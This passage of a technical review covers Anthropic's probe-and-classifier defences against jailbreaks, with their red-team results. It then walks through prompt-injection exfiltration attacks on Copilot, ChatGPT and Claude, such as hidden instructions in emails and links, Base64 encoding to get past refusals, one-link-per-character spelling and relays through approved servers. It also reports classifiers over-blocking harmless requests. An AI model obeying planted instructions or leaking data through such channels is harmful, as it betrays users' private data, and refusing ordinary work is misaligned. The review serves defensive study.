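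With this weighting, the probe doesn't need to flag a reply until harm appears, whereas the 2025 output classifier had to estimate from the first few words how the reply would end. In Anthropic's comparison, the new loss also led to fewer successful attacks than the 2025 method of training on the highest score so far.

#### How well the probe works

To compare probes with separate classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the small first-stage classifier and almost as many as the classifier based on Haiku 4.5. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and it performed worse when it read fewer. Its main weakness was that it flagged harmless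 scientific requests more often.

The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them stopped more attacks than either alone. In the final system, the probe reads everything. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system calculates

*z*_final = 0.55·*z*_probe + 0.45·*z*_classifier

A probe score of 2 (mildly suspicious) and a classifier score of −4 (fairly confident that the exchange is harmless) combine to −0.7, so the classifier's score outweighs the probe's. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a probe should be harder to fool, because an attacker can shape what the model writes more easily than its internal states. The probe and the classifier make different mistakes, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, since any two classifiers built in different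 ways would probably do the same.

This test was easier than live use in one important respect, because Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if a classifier flagged it at any point in the reply. Even a flag on the last sentence counted, although a user reading a streamed reply might already have seen the rest. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attacks succeed. A fairer test would grade only the text released before the flag, as a test for password leaks would have to.

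They also shortened the exchanges in this test to at most 20,000 tokens. The test therefore provides little evidence about requests scattered over a very long input, one of the two weaknesses the redesign had to fix.

### Comparing the four systems

Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

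| System | Guarded model | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative compute | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
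| Probe with Haiku 4.5 classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needed. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system on an earlier model. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how long users wait.

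#### Small counts

The evidence for better protection is weaker because the counts are so small. If the final system were no better than the first, attackers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time. One more discovery would have doubled the final system's rate to 0.010 per thousand queries, slightly worse than the two systems before it.

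Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate. If all four systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen about one time in 20. This calculation overstates the evidence that the newer systems are stronger, because it treats queries as independent. One red-teamer may send thousands of variations on a single idea, so the number of separate attempts is much lower than the number of queries.

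The time needed to find a weakness doesn't rise steadily from one system to the next either. Four attacks on the first system got answers to all eight questions at half detail, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. Only one attack did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the only one in the final system took 30.

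#### Different tests

The classifiers in the four tests also guarded models from different generations. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the earlier research found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. That is plausible for attacks that the classifier alone has to stop. But a newer model may also refuse more requests by itself, and a more capable one may be better at writing encoded text.

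For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. It also gave participants the old questions and their grading criteria for practice. Better-informed attackers should find more weaknesses, so these changes probably make the later systems look worse than they are. But Anthropic also reduced the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have led participants to report fewer of them.

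No participant found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half detail. For the cascade, the claim is only that no single jailbreak got all eight answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort, which shows how much a test depends on who takes part. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that every system tested could be broken, but that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models within six months. The hours of expert work needed to break a guard are probably a better measure of it than whether anyone has broken it yet.

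#### The refusal rate

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system classified real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. It ran for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the Haiku classifier. Out of a million requests, the Haiku classifier would check about 55,000 and refuse about 500, clearing more than 99% of the requests the probe flagged.

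Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most slightly above 0.05% and may be much lower. A reviewer would need to know how many of the 500 refusals would be justified, but the data don't show this.

Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% with the system published in 2025 to 0.05% with the new one. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for their own comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the drop about 32%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better training data and thresholds rather than from probes or cascades. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system.

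### Since January 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The institute recommends that defenders also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, because a monitor that checks each one separately cannot detect that someone is probing it.

Anthropic has extended the approach to new subjects. It released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and the development of advanced AI, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company calling them an extension of its earlier classifiers. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead and the user is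 told about the switch. A false alarm therefore gives the user a somewhat worse answer rather than no answer, so the designers can accept more false alarms.

They did accept more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards fired in under 5% of sessions. This figure can't be compared directly with Sonnet 4.5's 0.05%, since a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers cover more subjects. But the difference was noticeable in practice. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch.

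Anthropic made the classifiers this strict on purpose. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. The margin mattered that same month, when researchers at Amazon reported a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said the bypass exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies to a known technique and doesn't predict how the classifier will handle a new one.

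In August, Anthropic made the biology classifier less strict by rewriting its constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Because the classifier's rules are written down, Anthropic could make the correction within weeks. However, the classifier still blocks professional work in areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same request can come from a vaccine researcher or someone building a weapon. The conversation often doesn't show which, so Anthropic plans to give vetted researchers separate access.

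For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical jailbreak. "Critical" is the top level of a five-level severity scale that Anthropic has drafted for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Reporting no critical jailbreak is therefore a weaker claim than reporting no universal one.

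Since June, Anthropic has also used a check that runs after each reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation it has just had. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a human should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. It also avoids the problem of a small guard model that can't follow a larger model's code, since the same model writes and assesses the reply.

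On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The test treated the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so it didn't count harm that both methods missed. A prompt that has misled the model is still in its context during self-assessment and might mislead it again. A 1% false positive rate would be too high for blocking replies, but may be acceptable for choosing which conversations to examine more closely after the user has received the reply.

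## SearchLeak: a Copilot reply that leaked before it was cleaned

Checking a reply after the user has received it is too late if displaying the reply leaks data. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the security company Varonis, describes such a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot's safeguard made dangerous markup harmless only after the reply was finished, and by then the victim's browser had sent the data away. Varonis disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on 15 June 2026, after Microsoft had fixed it.

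The flaw was in Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files for an employee. A link to the search page can contain a query, and Copilot treated that query as instructions. An attacker could send an employee a link that made Copilot find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. The employee only had to click once, and link filters were unlikely to block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft site. In Varonis's example, the subject line contained a security code.

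The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* adds that the same researcher reported this technique in the consumer version of Copilot in August 2025. Microsoft patched that version in January 2026, but Enterprise Search still took instructions from a link.

### What loading an image gives away

Loading an image sends its full address to a server that can log it, as with the leaked password in the first section. The first part of the address names the server and the rest names the image. The server receives the image's name even if it has no such image. Marketers use this to learn who has opened their emails.

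Websites can limit such requests with a content security policy, a list of allowed servers that the site sends to the browser along with the page. The browser loads images, scripts and other items only from those servers. It checks only the destination, so the policy works equally well when the secret is split or encoded, which is an advantage over the pattern matching and guard models in earlier sections. However, a policy on images doesn't stop a user from clicking a link to another site.

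### Cleaning too late

Copilot's safeguard wrapped the reply in a code block, so that the browser would show any markup as plain text instead of acting on it. According to Varonis, events happened in this order:

1. Copilot began streaming a reply that included an image tag, the piece of markup that tells a browser to load an image.
2. The browser read the tag in the unfinished reply and requested the image.
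3. Copilot finished the reply.
4. The safeguard turned the markup into plain text.

Programmers call this a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first. The attacker needed little luck here. Suppose a reply has 200 tokens, the model writes 50 tokens per second, and the image tag is complete after 60 tokens. The browser can send its request after 1.2 seconds, but the safeguard can't start until after 4 seconds. A faster safeguard would not have helped, because almost all of the delay came from waiting for the reply to end.

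A guard model that checks complete replies would have acted just as late, and a streaming guard would have needed a hold-back buffer to stop the request.

### An approved server that fetched other addresses

The content security policy on Copilot's page blocked images from unknown servers but allowed Bing. When a user gives Bing's image search the address of an image, Bing's servers fetch the image to analyse it. The address in Copilot's reply therefore pointed to Bing and contained a second address, on the attacker's server, with the stolen subject line in it.

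The browser contacted Bing, as the policy allowed, and Bing fetched the second address. The policy applies only to the browser, so it had no effect on Bing's request. Engineers call this server-side request forgery, which means getting a trusted server to send a request the attacker has chosen.

Varonis recommends checking every approved domain for services that fetch URLs supplied by users. That is a lot of work for a company of Microsoft's size. In 2025, Copilot's image policy had 29 entries, 11 of which covered every subdomain of a site. Each of those sites can run many services, and any of them may gain a fetching feature after the check.

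### EchoLeak and the overlooked link format

That list comes from *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), which described an earlier flaw in Copilot, CVE-2025-32711. An EchoLeak attack started with an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other relevant material and follow the email's instructions. Microsoft's filter for prompt injections missed the email because the instructions appeared meant for the human recipient.

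Copilot also had a filter that removed external links from replies before the user could click them. Models usually write links in Markdown, a simple notation for formatted text. The address normally comes right after the link text, but Markdown also allows a label there, with the address elsewhere in the text, like a footnote. Copilot's filter removed links in the usual form but missed links and images in the footnote form.

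The content security policy still blocked images from the attacker's server, so Ravia and his colleagues searched the approved domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. One in SharePoint worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to a website, but another in Microsoft Teams needed no action from the victim.

EchoLeak got past Copilot's output safeguards because the filter, which acted before the reply was displayed, didn't recognise the link. In SearchLeak, the safeguard that would have neutralised the image tag acted too late. Both attacks then used an approved Microsoft service to get past the same kind of policy.

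Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He attributes these attacks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. An assistant for office work needs the private data and can hardly avoid reading outsiders' emails, so its ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to restrict.

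### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after receiving the report. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public information, Copilot now removes footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Aim Security, which found the flaw, also notes in its own *EchoLeak* that organisations can set Copilot to ignore external emails.

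These changes affect what Copilot reads and would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions arrived in a link. Bing was on the list of approved image servers in 2025 and was still approved when Varonis tested Copilot.

Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak critical, lists it as not exploited, and describes it as fully mitigated with no action needed from customers. It doesn't explain the fix. Microsoft could have broken the attack chain by no longer treating the query as instructions, by cleaning the reply as it streams, or by changing what Bing fetches.

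A later attack suggests that the fix did not close every route through Bing. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot in December. One of them again used an image address that Bing fetched, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). The researchers reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft patched the Bing one on 15 November. That flaw may have involved a different Bing feature from SearchLeak's, but if a company blocks only one relay at a time, researchers will probably find another.

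### Making output safe before anything acts on it

Both cases support the rule of making output safe before any component acts on it. Varonis recommends cleaning a streamed reply as the application displays it, not afterwards. Reddy and Gujral extend the rule to output that an application writes to other systems or uses in network requests.

The easiest way to follow the rule is to escape the text, which means replacing each "<" with a code that the browser displays as a less-than sign instead of treating it as the start of an HTML tag. Escaping works on one character at a time, so it adds no noticeable delay. If Copilot had escaped each chunk as it arrived, SearchLeak's image tag would have appeared as harmless text from the start.

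But escaping all markup also removes bold text, tables and useful links. To keep them, the renderer, which turns the reply into a formatted page, can show ordinary text immediately and hold back only unfinished markup. When a character might begin a tag or link, the renderer waits until the tag or link is complete, then checks it against a list of permitted elements and addresses. It shows anything that fails the check as text or leaves it out.

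At 50 tokens per second, or about 200 characters, the delays would be roughly as follows:

| Markup in the reply | When the renderer can decide | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| "<" in "x < 5" | at the following space, which rules out a tag | 0.005 seconds |
| A three-character tag for bold text | at the closing bracket | 0.01 seconds |
| A link of 120 characters | at the closing bracket | 0.6 seconds |
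| An image with a 300-character address | at the closing bracket | 1.5 seconds |
| A footnote-style link with its address 1,400 characters later | when the address is complete | 7 seconds |

A seven-second pause would annoy readers, but the renderer can avoid it by showing the link text as plain text immediately and making it clickable only after the address has arrived and passed the check. The same method works for ordinary links, which leaves images as the main source of delay, and the renderer can show placeholders for those. A bare web address has no closing bracket, so the renderer has to wait for the space or line break after it. If it created a link preview too early, it could send a request for an incomplete address, and another each time the address grew.

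A tag may also never close, so the renderer needs a limit on how much text it holds back. When it reaches the limit, it must escape the held text before releasing it. Otherwise, the next chunk could complete the unescaped tag in the browser. A password split between two chunks creates the same boundary problem.

The renderer also has to detect the end of a tag in the same place as the browser. A closing bracket inside quotation marks doesn't end an HTML tag, but a poorly written renderer may treat it as the end. Network monitors had this problem in the 1990s, when they reassembled traffic differently from the receiver, and a similar solution works here. The renderer builds a new tag from the parts it has approved instead of passing on the model's original markup.

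This approach would also have caught EchoLeak's links. Parsing Markdown turns both the usual and footnote forms of a link into the same kind of object, with text and an address. A filter that checks these objects doesn't need a separate rule for every way of writing a link.

### Which images to allow

Careful rendering doesn't stop approved servers from fetching other addresses. If the renderer accepts every Bing address, it will approve SearchLeak's image as soon as the tag is complete. Reddy and Gujral suggest removing the parameters (the values after the question mark in a web address) from permitted links. That would have removed the second address in SearchLeak, but it would also break harmless images whose size or version depends on a parameter.

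They also list a signed media proxy, a server through which the page loads all its images. Before showing an image, the application adds a cryptographic signature and an expiry time to its address. The proxy refuses any address without a valid signature, including those the model has made up. This protection fails if the application signs whatever addresses the model writes, because the proxy will then fetch them just as Bing did.

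Reddy and Gujral rate strict content security policies and signed proxies as effective against zero-click leaks, and checks on the format of the output as ineffective against images that load automatically. These ratings are theoretical, since Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments. The low rating for format checks also depends on what the check permits. A check that removed every image before display would stop this kind of leak, but it would also remove useful pictures. Many email programs instead load external images only when the reader asks for them.

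### Files and code

Programs other than browsers also act on an agent's output. Faisal reports that in another ReLeak attack, Copilot saved a document containing a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background processing later accessed the file, and the data left the company. Cleaning the chat window would not have helped, because the link was in the document. Either the document must be checked before Copilot saves it, or the program that processes it must not open links.

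The remaining ReLeak attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python programs in an environment that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. The attack did not involve a renderer, and a program can encode or split a secret in any way before sending it. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and patched it on 17 September 2026, about two months before it patched the other two.

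## URL rules for browsing agents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Copilot's image policy approved whole servers, and the attacks in the previous section succeeded because an approved server passed the data on. OpenAI and Anthropic approve individual web addresses instead. An agent that can't write its own addresses can't put a password into one, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise the password, even if it is split or encoded. But the agent can still convey information through its choice of which permitted address to open.

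### Why a list of trusted sites is not enough

The simplest URL rule is a domain allowlist, which lets the agent open any page on a list of trusted sites. OpenAI decided against relying on one for two reasons. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so an attacker may be able to route a request through a trusted site to their own server. People also use far more sites than a list can cover, so a strict list would cause frequent false alarms.

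According to Oasis Security's *Claudy Day*, Anthropic's website had such a redirect. An address starting with claude.com/redirect/ forwarded visitors to any site named in the rest of the address. Google Ads checks links by hostname, the part of an address that identifies the server, so an attacker could run a search ad that displayed claude.com but led somewhere else. This attack used the redirect to lure victims rather than to send data out, but a hostname check on an agent's requests would have the same weakness.

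A monitor can follow redirects and check where they end, but it is harder to stop leaks through an approved site that can store data for the attacker. Willison collects several examples in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In January 2026, he reported that the email assistant Superhuman allowed images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. A form can accept answers through its URL, so one malicious email could make the assistant submit the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form.

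The same month, the security company PromptArmor found a similar problem in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent. By default, Cowork could contact only certain domains, but as Willison (2026) explained, these included Anthropic's API. An attacker could put his own API key in the planted instructions, and the agent would upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described this use of Anthropic's API in 2025, in an attack on Claude's code interpreter. A domain check can't prevent these uploads, because both accounts use the same API domain.

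Some allowlists also contain mistakes. Google's programming tool Antigravity allowed webhook.site by default, although anyone can use that site to record incoming requests. Salesforce still trusted a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it themselves.

An allowlist is a strong defence if the agent needs only a few sites and none of them can store or forward data for a stranger. Most file-sharing, form and code-hosting services can do this, and they are among the sites an office agent needs most.

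### OpenAI's exact-address check

OpenAI's rule, published in January 2026, lets an agent load a URL automatically only if an independent crawler has already recorded exactly that URL. A crawler is a program that finds pages by following links across the public web. OpenAI's crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so it can't find a URL that the agent has just built from private data.

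The agent can open a news article whose address is in the index. But if planted instructions make it add a password to the end of the address, the result no longer matches the index entry, even if the password is encoded in Base64 or cut to its first four characters.

If an address doesn't match, either the agent has to try another site or the user sees the address with a warning that it may contain information from the conversation. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that, as far as its author knows, an address the user types into the chat counts as safe for that chat.

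The rule rarely gets in the way when the agent is researching an established topic, because the crawler has probably visited plenty of suitable pages. It is more restrictive for a page published an hour ago, an unlisted document, or a flight search whose address contains the dates. Many of these addresses are harmless, but the agent has to ask about them or skip them.

The check also protects only the features that use it. Embrace The Red points out that an earlier version, introduced in December 2023, was missing from ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI now applies its URL safeguards to navigation in its Atlas browser and to both searches and navigation in Deep Research, its agent for long research tasks. Search tools can also leak data. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on Notion's agent, whose search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms.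 Planted instructions could make the agent submit an address that contained a customer list.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) reports outside tests of ChatGPT in which none of 48 valid attempts to extract a secret succeeded, while the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when tested through the API. ChatGPT has several layers of protection, and the experiment could not determine whether the URL check or another layer stopped the attacks. Zero successes in 48 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

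### Anthropic's web_fetch rule

Claude opens web pages with a tool called web_fetch. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, it accepts only addresses that have already appeared in one of three places:

- the user's messages
- the results of tools that run in the developer's own software
- the results of earlier web searches or fetches

Claude can't open an address that it wrote itself, so an instruction to attach a password to an address and open it fails. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model that the request is legitimate.

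Anthropic's rule needs no index and lets users paste a link to a new or unlisted page, but it requires trusting more sources than OpenAI's does. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that developers often insert untrusted text, such as an email, into what the software treats as the user's message. Any link in that email is then permitted, even if an attacker created it five minutes earlier. OpenAI's check would reject that link unless the crawler had already found it.

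Tool results can also repeat text that Claude wrote. If Claude writes a program that prints an address with a password in it, the address comes back as a tool result and becomes permitted. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer Chinese-language version of the documentation, describes a setting that prevents this. Developers can exclude the results of particular tools, such as one that runs code, or turn off any of the three sources entirely. All three are on by default.

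The newer version of the tool also refuses addresses that seem to contain a password or API key, unless the credential came from the user or the developer's instructions. Unlike the other rules, this one depends on recognising the secret, so it probably misses some that are encoded or split.

The rule makes Claude less useful because it can't guess an address, however obvious. It can't change "page=1" to "page=2" or try the usual address for a company's pricing page. It has to find the page through a search or ask the user for a link. It also can't open an address that appears only in the developer's standing instructions, so the developer has to repeat the address in a user message.

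Anthropic warns that some risk remains, and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. If leaks are a concern, it suggests limiting the number of fetches, restricting the domains or turning the tool off.

### How much a choice of links can carry

Suppose an attacker controls a website with 36 permitted pages, one for each letter and digit. The agent can't add anything to the pages' URLs, but it can open the page that stands for the first character of a secret. The attacker reads the character from the server's log, and each request looks like ordinary browsing.

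One choice among 36 links carries at most 5.2 bits, by the log₂ *n* rule from the section on data loss prevention. If the agent opens five different pages, there are 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 = 45,239,040 possible sequences, so its choice carries at most about 25.4 bits. The table compares this with smaller and larger sites.

| Permitted links | Bits per choice | Five fetches, repeats allowed | Five fetches, no repeats |
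|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 49.8 | 49.8 |

These are upper limits because they assume the agent makes no mistakes and the attacker sees every request in order. If the requests arrive in random order, the attacker learns only which five of the 36 pages the agent opened. There are 376,992 possible sets of five, so knowing which set it was gives the attacker 18.5 bits.

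An agent choosing among 36 links can leak a six-digit security code in four fetches, even without fetching any link twice, because the code has only a million possible values. Leaking the 178 random bits in one of GitHub's 40-character tokens takes 35 fetches with 36 links, or 18 with 1,000. A 100-kilobyte customer list would take about 155,000 fetches with 36 links, which would be slow and easy to notice.

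An agent that can write its own addresses could leak nearly 1,500 bits per request with a Base64-style encoding, since web_fetch accepts addresses of up to 250 characters. Restricting the agent to 36 fixed links cuts that by a factor of almost 300. The URL rules therefore work well against the theft of whole files and databases, but a short secret can still get out within a normal browsing session.

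### ZombieAgent

OpenAI introduced its URL rules in stages, partly in response to attacks. One of these attacks was the restructuring email from the first section, which the security company Radware had reported in June 2025. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, Deep Research often refused to put the employee's details into a URL in readable form, but complied in every repeated test when told to convert them to Base64 first. OpenAI gives a lower success rate for the attack, 50%.

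OpenAI fixed this in early August and then stopped ChatGPT from modifying URLs, so it could open an address only exactly as received. In January 2026, Radware's *ZombieAgent* disclosed a way around that rule. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made link for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening these links one after another, without changing any of them.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now refuses to open links from emails unless the links appear in a well-known public index. Links made for a single attack should therefore fail.

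An attacker can still leak data through pages already in the index by assigning a meaning to each one. Embrace The Red, which described the idea in 2023, notes that any larger website or blog probably has at least 36 indexed pages, and that an attacker could assign meanings to thousands. OpenAI's paper on the exact-address check acknowledges the technique. The crawler can confirm that an address existed before the conversation, but not what the attacker and the agent are using it to represent.

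### The gap in web_fetch

Claude's chat app had a similar weakness. Willison (2026) reported in July that a researcher, Ayush Paul, had used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory of earlier conversations.

The app's version of web_fetch could open addresses from the user or the search tool, and links on any page it had already fetched. Paul built a site where each page linked to further pages, one per letter, and gave Claude a plausible reason to navigate to the user's profile. The site showed these pages only to Claude, which made the attack harder to discover.

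This gap was wider than the one that remains under OpenAI's rule. A server can create each page, with new links, when Claude requests it, so none of the addresses has to exist before the conversation. The attacker also never needs Claude to open the same address twice.

Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It has since stopped the app from following links on fetched pages. According to its documentation, the API still permits addresses from earlier fetches by default, but developers can exclude them.

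### Leaks without an instruction to leak

In both attacks, planted text told the agent to spell something out, and a model that recognised the trick could refuse. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* that an agent can reveal private information just by choosing the links that suit its task.

In their main example, a user asks why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 for children. While researching the question, the agent finds a link to the attacker's site, which offers one page on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms. The agent picks biological mechanisms, then chooses immune response over pathogenesis on the next page. The attacker now knows roughly what the user wants to know, although the agent has sent no private text.

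With four links per page, the agents made a visible request in 98.7% of trials, and the attacker inferred the right topic in 93.8% of those. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly across the other three topics, each page revealed about 1.5 of the possible 2 bits of information. Liang and colleagues also tried encoding the answer in the number, order or timing of requests, but the choice of link worked best.

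The full system used an average of 6.5 such pages per question. On 500 questions from Stack Exchange, it recovered the main concepts with an average F1 of 0.89. Four existing defences for agents changed that score by less than 0.03, which is unsurprising because the agent was doing what its user had asked. An exact-address check would limit the attacker to pages a crawler had already seen, but the agent would still have to choose among them.

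This channel suits an attacker who wants to know what someone is working on. It is much less useful for stealing a password, because the agent's browsing would not normally depend on the password's characters.

### Ways to narrow the channel

Embrace The Red suggests that the agent keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refuse to open the same address twice in a session. If the agent uses a stored copy, the attacker's server receives only the first request. This causes few problems unless the agent has to check something that changes, such as a price.

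Banning repeat fetches also gives little protection. With 36 links and five fetches, the ban reduces what the agent can leak by less than half a bit. Even if the agent opens each link only once, the order of all 36 can carry about 138 bits, more than a 128-bit key. The ban does make it awkward to spell out text with one link per character, since characters repeat. But Radware's researchers already used a separate set of links for each position in the text to keep the characters in order, which also avoids repeats.

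A per-session limit doesn't stop an attacker who can collect data over several sessions. Radware also showed that a malicious file could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data in later chats. An attacker who gets 25 bits from each of eight sessions has 200 bits, which is enough for a GitHub token.

#### Fewer sources of links

Refusing to follow links on fetched pages prevents an attacker from creating new addresses as the agent browses. This is a better defence than banning repeats, but it makes the agent worse at reading websites. An agent that opens a manual's contents page can't continue to chapter 3 unless a search returns that chapter or the user pastes the link. The attacker may also get a set of pages into the search results, which restores a limited choice of addresses.

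#### Asking the user

A confirmation dialog helps most when the address visibly contains private data. In a link-choice attack, each address looks harmless on its own, so the user would have to notice a pattern across many of them. Users would also have had trouble recognizing private data in ShadowLeak's Base64 string.

Users also approve things they shouldn't. Willison reports an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid developers, in which each session included one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published to support an automated alternative that it says would have blocked 89% of these commands. The experiment tested commands rather than links, but if so few people refuse an obviously dangerous command, we can't expect many to refuse an innocent-looking link.

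#### Reading only stored pages

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting in which ChatGPT reads web pages only from OpenAI's own stored copies. No live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network, so an attacker's server receives no requests and the attacker learns nothing from the agent's choice of links. OpenAI launched the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

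These restrictions significantly limit what users can do. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the features they lose, including Deep Research, agent mode, images from the web and file downloads. Browsing also becomes less reliable. According to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, stored pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date, and pages behind a login may be unavailable. If a user asks about a page that isn't stored, ChatGPT can't retrieve it.

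OpenAI considers the setting unnecessary for most people and doesn't guarantee that it prevents every leak. Connected apps can still send data out if an administrator allows it, and the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

#### Fetching more than the agent needs

Liang and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps live browsing. Their software downloads a set of pages without using any private information to select them, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. If a page offers four links and the software always downloads all four, the attacker can't tell which one the agent wanted. This method reduced the F1 score of their own attack from 0.89 to 0.39 without extra work for the language model.

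The attacker therefore still learned something. The method also needs extra downloads. Fetching all four links on a small page adds little work, but a large site has many more to fetch. If the software downloads only some of them, it may miss the page the agent needs.

#### A budget in bits

A monitor could limit how much information the agent sends instead of limiting its choice of links. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) gives each destination a budget of bits that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Metere acknowledges that one bit can always leak, because the agent can choose whether to send anything.

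Metere's budget covers data hidden in messages, but a monitor could apply the same method to link choices, counting 5.2 bits for each choice among 36 links. Setting the budget would be difficult because an agent that opens 50 such links on one documentation site would use up to 260 bits, more than a GitHub token contains. A budget small enough to protect the token would therefore interrupt legitimate research unless the monitor exempted sites that the user had named.

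## A secret split across several tool calls: the Silent Egress experiment

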